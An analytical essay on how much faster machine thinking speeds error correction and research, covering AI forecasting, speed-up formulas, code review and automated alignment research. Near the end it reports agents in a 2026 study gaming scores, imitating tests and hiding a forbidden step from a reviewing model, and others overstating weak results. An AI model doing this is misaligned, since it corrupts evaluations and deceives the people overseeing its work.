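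Pass@k is an imperfect measure of range. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a pass@10 of 99.9%, so a high score at large k may reflect lucky guesses. A language model also gives some probability to almost any text, much as Ashby's random sequences contain every answer. If a base model finds a proof once in a billion attempts and the trained model finds it in half of its attempts, the proof was within the base model's range only in a sense that is useless in practice.

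If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning has much the same effect as speed. The base model could match or beat the trained one if it ran fast enough to make many more attempts and had a reliable checker to choose among them. But if *ProRL* is right, the trained model can do some things that the base model couldn't do just by running faster, at least at any realistic speed.

### Forecasting against skilled people

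Forecasting tests epistemic rationality more directly than mathematics does. Forecasters state probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers, and their scores depend on both calibration and how well they tell likely events from unlikely ones. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, reported that people were still better forecasters than AI systems. It projected that AI systems might overtake its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professionals by mid-2027.

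In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that this means the two were statistically indistinguishable. They could still differ by an amount too small for the test to detect.

On 5 September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. With so many entrants, the winner probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

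A year earlier, the same author doubted that language models could compete with the best people. He now considers speed their main advantage, since a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. A model can look up how often similar events have happened for nearly every part of a forecast. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic. This supports the self-correction argument, since some errors of human judgment seem to come from shortcuts that a faster forecaster doesn't need.

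But most of that speed goes into reading, which gives the system more data as well as more computation. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* attributes the systems' success to large amounts of public and private data. Mantic, a British company, gives its system datasets that others can't easily get, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide which pundits to use. Some systems combine models from different developers and have them debate the answer.

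The developers can also learn from past events by giving a model only the information that was available beforehand, seeing what it predicts, changing its instructions and running the same question again. A person who knows how an election ended can't forecast it afresh. Sotala's digital minds would run the same kind of controlled test, with known answers, on copies of themselves, but here people choose the changes.

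Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a typical system as an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides its research. In November 2026, the blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated that general models were about six months behind these specialised systems, which suggests that much of their advantage comes from the surrounding program and data. It is also unclear how far their success extends to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, and the experts the blog's author consulted thought AI systems were still behind the best people.

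These comparisons don't isolate the effect of speed. To measure that, an experimenter would have to give one model the same documents every time, vary only how long it reasons, and score its probabilities over many questions.

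## What faster thinking gains when tests take time

A forecasting system that does a week's research in half an hour still has to wait for election day to learn whether it was right. Many other tests take as long for a fast mind as for a slow one. How much these waits delay a fast mind's self-correction depends on how much of its error it can remove only by observing something new, rather than by thinking about evidence it already has.

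### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks that people who expect sudden progress from machines confuse intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he uses the title word for the belief that problems can be solved just by thinking hard enough about them. He was answering a scenario in which a new machine solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins by email, and has basic nanotechnology two days later.

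Kelly replies that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Biologists would have to run many more experiments, and no machine can speed up a cell's metabolism. He adds that even if physicists were 1,000 times smarter, they would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

A fast machine might simulate the cell instead. Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that researchers still have to test it against the subject at the subject's own pace. He accepts that simulations help identify the most promising paths and that machines will speed up science.

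The remark about the collider is too strong. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity. Physicists learned something new from this, though Einstein needed no new observations of Mercury. Kelly's argument is strongest when many answers fit the existing data equally well.

### The alien message

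Yudkowsky thinks existing data contain far more than people have extracted from them. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern visible only from Earth. After about six weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid something like a frame of video. The next grid arrives ten years later. By then, scientists have narrowed the possibilities to two main theories, that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space or that it encodes a cellular automaton (a pattern that changes step by step according to simple rules).

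The second grid supports the five-dimensional theory, and by the fifth the scientists can predict what they will see. They work out that their universe is a simulation run by aliens who are slow and not very intelligent. People then spend half a billion years learning to outwit the aliens, while only three days pass for the aliens.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame showing a falling apple, though perhaps not as the most likely hypothesis. He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But even within that limit, about 20 bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a short video contains millions of bits, though many are redundant.

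His standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, and updates those probabilities on the evidence. As he says, this would take infinite computing power. It also has the largest set of hypotheses any computer could use, whereas a machine that is only faster than its creators starts with the hypotheses they can think of.

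A computational physicist argued in the 2023 post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. Three frames give only two distances and therefore one estimate of acceleration, which Newton's theory explains. For an apple near the ground, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. Newton's law is also much simpler to write down. The superintelligence might have general relativity on its list of hypotheses, which is all Yudkowsky claims, but it would need other data, such as Mercury's orbit, to rank that theory first.

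The scientists in the story also have advantages besides speed, since their average IQ is 140 and almost the whole planet works on the problem. The copied researcher, at 1,000 times normal speed, would get ten years of thinking time for each frame only if the frames arrived about every four days.

Progress also depended on observation. After ten years of thought, two theories remained, and the first 128 bits of the second grid, about two minutes of flickering, were enough to favour one of them. The third grid forced a major revision of that theory. If knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, as Deutsch holds, the conjectures came from the years of thought and much of the criticism came from the new grids. But those two minutes were so informative only because people had already worked out what each theory predicted.

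Kelly assumes that scientists have already used most of what their data can tell them, and Yudkowsky assumes that they have barely started. Either could be right, depending on the question. The medical archive probably contains enough evidence to correct the researcher's faith in small trials, but she can't learn from it whether a compound that nobody has taken is safe.

Protein folding is a mixed case. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, and far faster. But it had learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over about half a century.

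### The speed-up formula

Suppose the researcher has a ten-year project that consists of six years of thinking and four years of waiting for trials. Her copy does the thinking in about two days but still waits four years for the trials. If f is the share of the work that is thinking, and s is the factor by which thinking speeds up, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting in place of the work that can't run in parallel. With f = 0.6 and s = 1,000, research runs 2.5 times faster. With f = 0.99, it runs about 91 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make research only 2.5 and 100 times faster, respectively. When f is 0.6, thinking ten times faster already makes research 2.2 times faster, so a further hundredfold increase in thinking speed adds very little.

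Kelly suspects that thinking is only a small part of science. If it took up 20% of research time (f = 0.2), thinking 1,000 times faster would speed up research by just 25%.

One reply is that a better thinker also chooses better experiments and needs fewer of them. Suppose a cable has 1,000 joints and one is broken. An engineer who tests the joints in order from one end will need about 500 tests on average. One who tests whether the signal reaches the middle, and then keeps halving the section that contains the fault, will need about ten. If thought reduces the time spent on experiments by a factor of e, the speed-up becomes

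1/((1 − f)/e + f/s)

With f = 0.6 and s = 1,000, cutting the trials from four years to one makes the project 9.9 times as fast instead of 2.5 times. Even if the copy did 100 times as much thinking to shorten the trials, those 600 years of thought would take it about seven months, and it would finish the project in 1.6 years.

So f describes how the creators divide their time, not a fixed property of the field, and a faster mind would divide its time differently. Some evidence suggests that machines can choose research steps well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat people at making AI research decisions 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. However, Anthropic was assessing its own model, and Mythos differs from people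 in much more than speed.

Even a thinker that chooses the best experiments has to wait for results. No strategy can find the broken joint in fewer than about ten yes-or-no tests on average, because each test provides at most one bit of information. Scientists can run experiments side by side if they have the money, but not when the design of each depends on the result of the last. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however good its design.

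### Where the verdict comes fast, late or never

Tests involve the least waiting in mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions found by an internal version of Astra in subjects from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. Finding all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean so that software could check it.

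Mathematicians have to check any proof that has not been formalised. OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026 and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Many of the more than 700 manuscripts it released in October came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors. If an expert needed two weeks to check each of those results, checking 100 would take nearly four years.

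Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. People still have to check the meaning, though the statement is usually much shorter than its proof. A fast machine can therefore correct its formalised mathematics at close to its own speed, but it can correct its other mathematics only as fast as people can check it.

A forecast can't be checked until the date it refers to, however fast the forecaster thinks. A machine that thinks 1,000 times as fast as people will do the equivalent of 10,000 years of human thinking before it learns whether a ten-year forecast was right. Auditing procedures such as multicalibration don't help until there are outcomes to compare with the forecasts. The machine can practise on past events and on questions about next month, but being well calibrated on those doesn't guarantee being well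 calibrated about the next decade.

In medicine, replacing a slow test with a faster one can mislead doctors. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. They could see within days that the drugs did this. But in 1989, researchers who had counted deaths in a large trial reported that more patients had died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. The doctors' theory that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths was reasonable and fitted the data they had, so a machine that reasoned as they did, only faster, would probably have believed it too.

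A fast thinker could finish work in philosophy quickly, because almost nothing in it has to wait for an experiment, but with no outside check its conclusions could still be wrong. Thought alone can expose errors in philosophy. In 1963, Edmund Gettier took three pages to undermine the view that knowledge is justified true belief, by describing people who had justified true beliefs but, as most readers agreed, did not have knowledge. His test was the readers' judgment about his examples, and no later observation will show whether they judged correctly. If a fast copy of a philosopher shares a mistaken intuition with its creators, its theories may become more and more consistent with that mistake. The speed-up formula would not reflect this error, because it measures only how soon the work is finished.

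### When production outruns review

Software companies have recently tested what happens when one step speeds up and the next does not. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone adds it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

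Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

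He and colleagues did not find that developers had to undo changes more often, though they caution that this measure misses many defects. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, and their more cautious estimate of the gain from AI is about 1.5-fold. Changes written by AI took about 20% longer from first human review to completion but didn't go through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a different analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for code written by AI.

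The company reached its target partly by checking less. Skipping a test and designing a better one have the same effect in the speed-up formula, because both reduce waiting, but they are very different for a mind trying to correct its errors. Automated reviewers may be good, but Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tend to accept mistakes like their own, so a program that reviews another program's work isn't necessarily an independent check.

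In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate from data on more than 100,000 developers that AI tools together increased the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. New apps became more common in four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of them in the first three months after launch did not increase. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers matched adopters with similar developers from a year earlier.

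To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. How much faster production at one stage helps depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In a simple version with a single stage, multiplying an input with weight f by s raises output by a factor of

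(f·s^ρ + 1 − f)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and this is the speed-up formula. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ −3. With f = 0.6 and s = 1,000, the gain is then only 1.36-fold instead of 2.5-fold. The speed-up formula fits a single researcher who can start the next trial as soon as she has finished thinking, but not a company with ten times as much code and the same number of reviewers, which can't move on as soon as the code is written.

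### Feedback in AI research

AI research could be an exception if faster machines also speed up the work that makes machines better. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such feedback would keep accelerating progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. In their model, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

- the growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms for each 1% of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1%
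- the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score
- the number of points gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, about 6.5

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point must make research roughly 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the benefit of AI to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so the threshold may be close. They describe the calculation as rough.

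Experiments are one possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If testing a new idea takes weeks on thousands of chips, thinking of ideas faster mostly means more ideas waiting to be tested. But in a note on the paper (METR, 2026), two of its authors write that the evidence for any one bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

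*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. Suppose each round of improvement doubles productivity, and training, testing and deploying the new system takes six months. Productivity then only quadruples each year, even if the machines finish their thinking for each round in an afternoon.

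Cunningham and colleagues think any near-term self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in subjects where machines can easily check their own work, such as software, games and mathematics. A machine could therefore become far more reliable than its creators about theorems while both were still waiting to find out which drugs work.

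## Whether to improve human reasoning first or build the machine first

Before a very fast machine exists, people can work on improving their own reasoning or on building the machine. If the machine gets its rationality from its designers' theory of knowledge, it will inherit that theory's mistakes, so the designers should improve the theory first. If the machine can correct itself, it will find those mistakes sooner than they would, so they should concentrate on building one that does this safely. Safety needs separate work, because a machine that corrects its false beliefs may still keep a harmful goal and pursue it more effectively.

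### Temple's open letter

In November 2017, Temple, writing as curi, wrote an open letter to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In the discussion below the letter, he called epistemology, the study of how to create and judge knowledge, the most important intellectual field because every other field uses reason (curi, 2017, *Open Letter to MIRI + Tons of Interesting Discussion*). In 2011, he had warned LessWrong that projects such as inventing an AI would run into unforeseen obstacles if the philosophy behind them was mistaken. One of his supporters in the 2017 discussion expected the breakthrough in AGI to come from epistemology, and thought people would solve such problems faster once millions of them reasoned better.

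A commenter called Lumifer told this supporter that saying epistemology helps people think wasn't enough, since morning coffee does that too. Lumifer said the supporter had to show that the effect would be significant and suited to the task, and that epistemology was the best use of the available resources.

This was a fair demand, and neither Temple nor his supporter really met it. Temple estimated that 1,000 people who had learned the right philosophy in depth would be enough to transform the world. But he said you can't patch people like computer code, because they have to do about 90% of the work of changing their minds themselves. His supporter complained that Deutsch had spent years promoting a related philosophy of child-rearing and that only a tiny minority understood it. If better reasoning spreads this slowly among people, that is a reason to put it into a machine, which its developers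 can copy.

EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes MIRI's mission, which was to develop formal tools for designing and analysing general AI systems so that such systems would be safer once they existed. MIRI could also get better reasoning more quickly by recruiting people who already reasoned well than by reforming epistemology. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's representative said that one reason to focus on technical research was that it attracted very able people more easily than strategy research did. MIRI wanted those people to think about strategy too. But very able people can still be biased, as studies of the bias blind spot suggest.

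The two sides agreed more than the tone of their discussion suggests. Yudkowsky had spent years writing essays on human rationality, partly because he thought people needed them to think clearly about AI. He and Temple disagreed mainly about which theory of knowledge was right.

In the 2011 discussion, a commenter said that whether AIs could be more rational than people was irrelevant. Temple asked what good AIs would be if they weren't. He could think of some uses but nothing huge, and he thought AIs without exceptional rationality couldn't be expected to transform the world quickly.

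### A worked comparison

A machine could be very useful without having better methods than people. Suppose people's theory of knowledge contains 100 errors and they remove one a year, or 1.2 a year if they first improve their methods. After ten years, a machine that removes errors at 100 times the original rate takes over. It needs 0.90 years to remove the 90 errors left by the original methods, or 0.88 years to remove the 88 left by the better ones. Improving the methods first therefore removes the last error only about a week sooner.

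In general, if people remove r errors a year, the machine arrives after T years and it removes m errors a year, the total time in years is

T + (100 − rT)/m

Better methods save more time if they also improve the machine or help people build it sooner:

| What the better methods speed up | r | T | m | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10.90 |
| People's own corrections | 1.2 | 10 | 100 | 10.88 |
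| People's and the machine's corrections | 1.2 | 10 | 120 | 10.73 |
| Both of these, and building the machine | 1.2 | 8.33 | 120 | 9.08 |

Temple's argument is strongest in the last two rows. He thinks an AI's rationality will depend on how well somebody educates it, so a better theory of knowledge would raise m as well as r. His supporter's claim that better reasoning would produce AGI sooner concerns T, which makes the largest difference in the table. But neither gave evidence for a figure such as 20%.

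The machine's methods matter much more if its speed gives it only a small advantage. Suppose it has to wait for trials and so corrects errors at only 2.5 times the original human rate, as in the earlier example of a ten-year project. It then needs 36 years to remove 90 errors. With methods that are 20% better, it removes three a year and clears the remaining 88 in about 29 years, so the improvement saves almost seven years.

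Which errors people work on can matter more than how fast they remove them. Suppose that ten of the 100 errors each take a year to remove, however fast the thinker, because each requires a year-long trial whose design depends on the result of the previous one. If people spend their ten years on these errors, the machine removes the other 90 in 0.90 years, and the work takes 10.9 years in total. If people instead spend the ten years on errors that thought alone can remove, the machine still needs ten more years for the trials, and the work takes about 20 years.

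If the machine will be very fast, people should leave it the errors that can be corrected by thought alone and start slow trials now. They should also work on errors that it can't detect with the methods they give it. A medical researcher who expects a fast copy of herself to take over in ten years would do better to begin a ten-year trial than to reread the archive.

The comparison assumes that people will eventually correct every error and that none does permanent harm. If so, postponing the machine by a year to work on theory delays the final result by almost a year. But the assumptions fail for decisions that people make before the machine exists, such as what to reward it for and whether to build it at all. MIRI now aims to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. It doesn't consider alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, on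 track to be solved before the leading companies build such a system. If MIRI is right, a year's delay would be worth accepting to avoid a mistake that nobody could later correct.

### Choosing which errors to look for

A reasoner trying to remove its errors must first decide where to look, and its biases affect that decision. Suppose the medical researcher lists 100 habits of thought that might be mistaken, and checking each takes a month. She puts "trusting small trials" last on the list because that habit seems obviously sound to her. She will reach it after more than eight years, but a copy running 1,000 times faster will reach it in three days. Speed makes a bad order almost harmless if the error is on the list. If she never lists it, the copy will finish in three days without finding the error and believe it has checked itself thoroughly.

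Order matters even for a fast machine when one correction destroys the evidence for another. Suppose a researcher trusts both small and large trials, whose results sometimes conflict. If she starts by judging the large trials against the small ones, she may decide that the large ones are badly run and discard them, leaving nothing in her archive to contradict the small ones. Had she started by checking the small trials against the large ones, she would have discovered that the small ones exaggerate effects. A machine can likewise start with the same beliefs and speed but reach opposite views depending on the order, and whichever method it keeps may look sound by that method's own standards. To choose the better order, it would already need some idea of which trials to trust more.

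Temple pressed a similar point against LessWrong as a whole. He asked its members, supposing that he, Popper and Deutsch were right, "how will y'all stop being wrong?" One commenter answered that the same could be asked about thousands of philosophers, and that it made sense to attend to those most likely to be useful. Another objected that Temple was trying to create a social obligation to read 10,000 words of his writing and write a few thousand in reply. Both answers are reasonable for people with little time, but they rely on readers' existing judgment about whom to read. If that judgment is biased, those readers may never read the critic who could correct it.

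Speed partly solves this problem. Reading 10,000 words by each of 1,000 philosophers, at 250 words a minute, would take a person about 17 forty-hour weeks, but a machine 100 times faster would need less than seven hours. It would have time to read even critics it expected to be wrong. But it would still have to judge their arguments by the standards it started with, so it might read a correct criticism and reject it.

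### Not knowing how philosophy makes progress

The cryptographer Wei Dai has worried for years that people don't know how they make progress in philosophy. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), he described three ways to give an AI sound philosophical views. Its builders could solve the philosophical problems themselves and program in the answers. They could have the AI consult human minds without understanding how those minds do philosophy. Or they could learn what doing philosophy consists of and program the AI to do it, which would require a theory that nobody has. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he noted that we understand the nature of philosophy much less well than that of science or mathematics. He feared that a powerful civilisation guided by wrong philosophical ideas would waste most of what it could achieve.

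The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended a lower standard in an exchange with Wei Dai. He argued that an AI doesn't need to be good at philosophy if it wants to defer to people about it and handles its uncertainty in the way they would want. He imagined an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks 100 times faster than his employer, and saw no reason why such an employee couldn't defer. Wei Dai asked how that employee would recognise a philosophical problem, especially one that nobody had yet noticed.

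He also thought deference would be hard to maintain under time pressure. In his example, another AI proposes merging two AI systems under a new design and warns that every second of delay weakens the owner's bargaining position. The owner's AI finds no obvious flaw but can't tell whether the new design would preserve the owner's values in the long run, so it asks for guidance. It also advises the owner not to read the arguments, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might manipulate readers. Christiano replied that people could supply much of the philosophical guidance in advance, during training, if the AI could learn from it. He regarded improving our philosophy and keeping control of AI as separate problems, and thought a solution to one shouldn't have to solve the other.

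Deference keeps people in charge, but it doesn't make anyone more rational. If the employee refers every philosophical question to an employer who thinks at normal speed, the answers come no faster than before and contain the employer's mistakes. So philosophy done before the machine arrives would keep its value longer than work on errors the machine could correct itself.

Wei Dai's concern applies less to a copied human mind than to a machine that people train. The copy would have whatever ability human philosophers have, even if nobody could explain that ability. Developers who train a machine mainly on problems with checkable answers may get one that is excellent at engineering but mediocre at judging philosophical arguments.

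The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, is more hopeful about delegating such work. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), he ranked kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate them. Work that raises a measurable score is the easiest, ordinary empirical science is next, and conceptual work, which is closer to philosophy, is the hardest. He suggested that machines could help with the empirical work first, including research into how far people can trust machines with the conceptual work. This order seems sensible, though success on questions that people can check won't directly show how the machines behave on questions that people can't check.

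In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith expects AIs to face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them in advance. He wants AIs to extend human concepts to new cases in ways that people would endorse on reflection. This would give the machine a standard without first requiring a complete theory of philosophy. But if people would still endorse a mistaken view after much reflection, a machine that met the standard would endorse it too.

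### Two tests of automated research

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how much of this work machines can already do. In one, people had chosen the measures of success in advance, while in the other the machines had to judge what would count as an answer.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that would correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the model with each one for about 30 minutes, and shared their results. A separate program scored each method on three to five tests by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The program then took the geometric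 mean of the results, so a method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps scored 40%, and one that left any test unimproved scored zero.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the faults in almost all comparisons when another program held open-ended conversations with the models. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly reduced the models' general abilities.

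For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best machine method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed ideas, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people.

The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result was the highest score among roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be about 8 points above the average.

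The researchers also started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, to test whether human guidance helped. The guided runs did no better, which is some evidence that people needn't spend time suggesting where to search, at least for problems like these. But every run began with a survey of human research, and people had chosen the faults and the tests. The choice of tests mattered a great deal, because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised for a single test.

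Chen and colleagues found cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. That reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots and missed some cases.

The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers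 rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to the original authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

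A lack of speed probably didn't limit the agents. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for running the model unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also asked AI reviewers for dozens of rounds of criticism, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents usually just added caveats to their findings and carried on. Models in earlier experiments could often repair a mistake once they knew where it was, but these agents knew about many of their faults and still couldn't design better research.

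Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software is a less likely explanation. They plan to test more papers and newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

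The main experiments in both studies used the same model, so the difference in results is probably due largely to the tasks. Chen's agents could try about 150 methods and learn from a score after each one, so extra computation was useful. Kirgis's agents had no comparable way to tell whether they had answered the question. If people want a fast machine to correct errors in open-ended research, one of the most useful things they can do beforehand is work out how to recognise a good answer.
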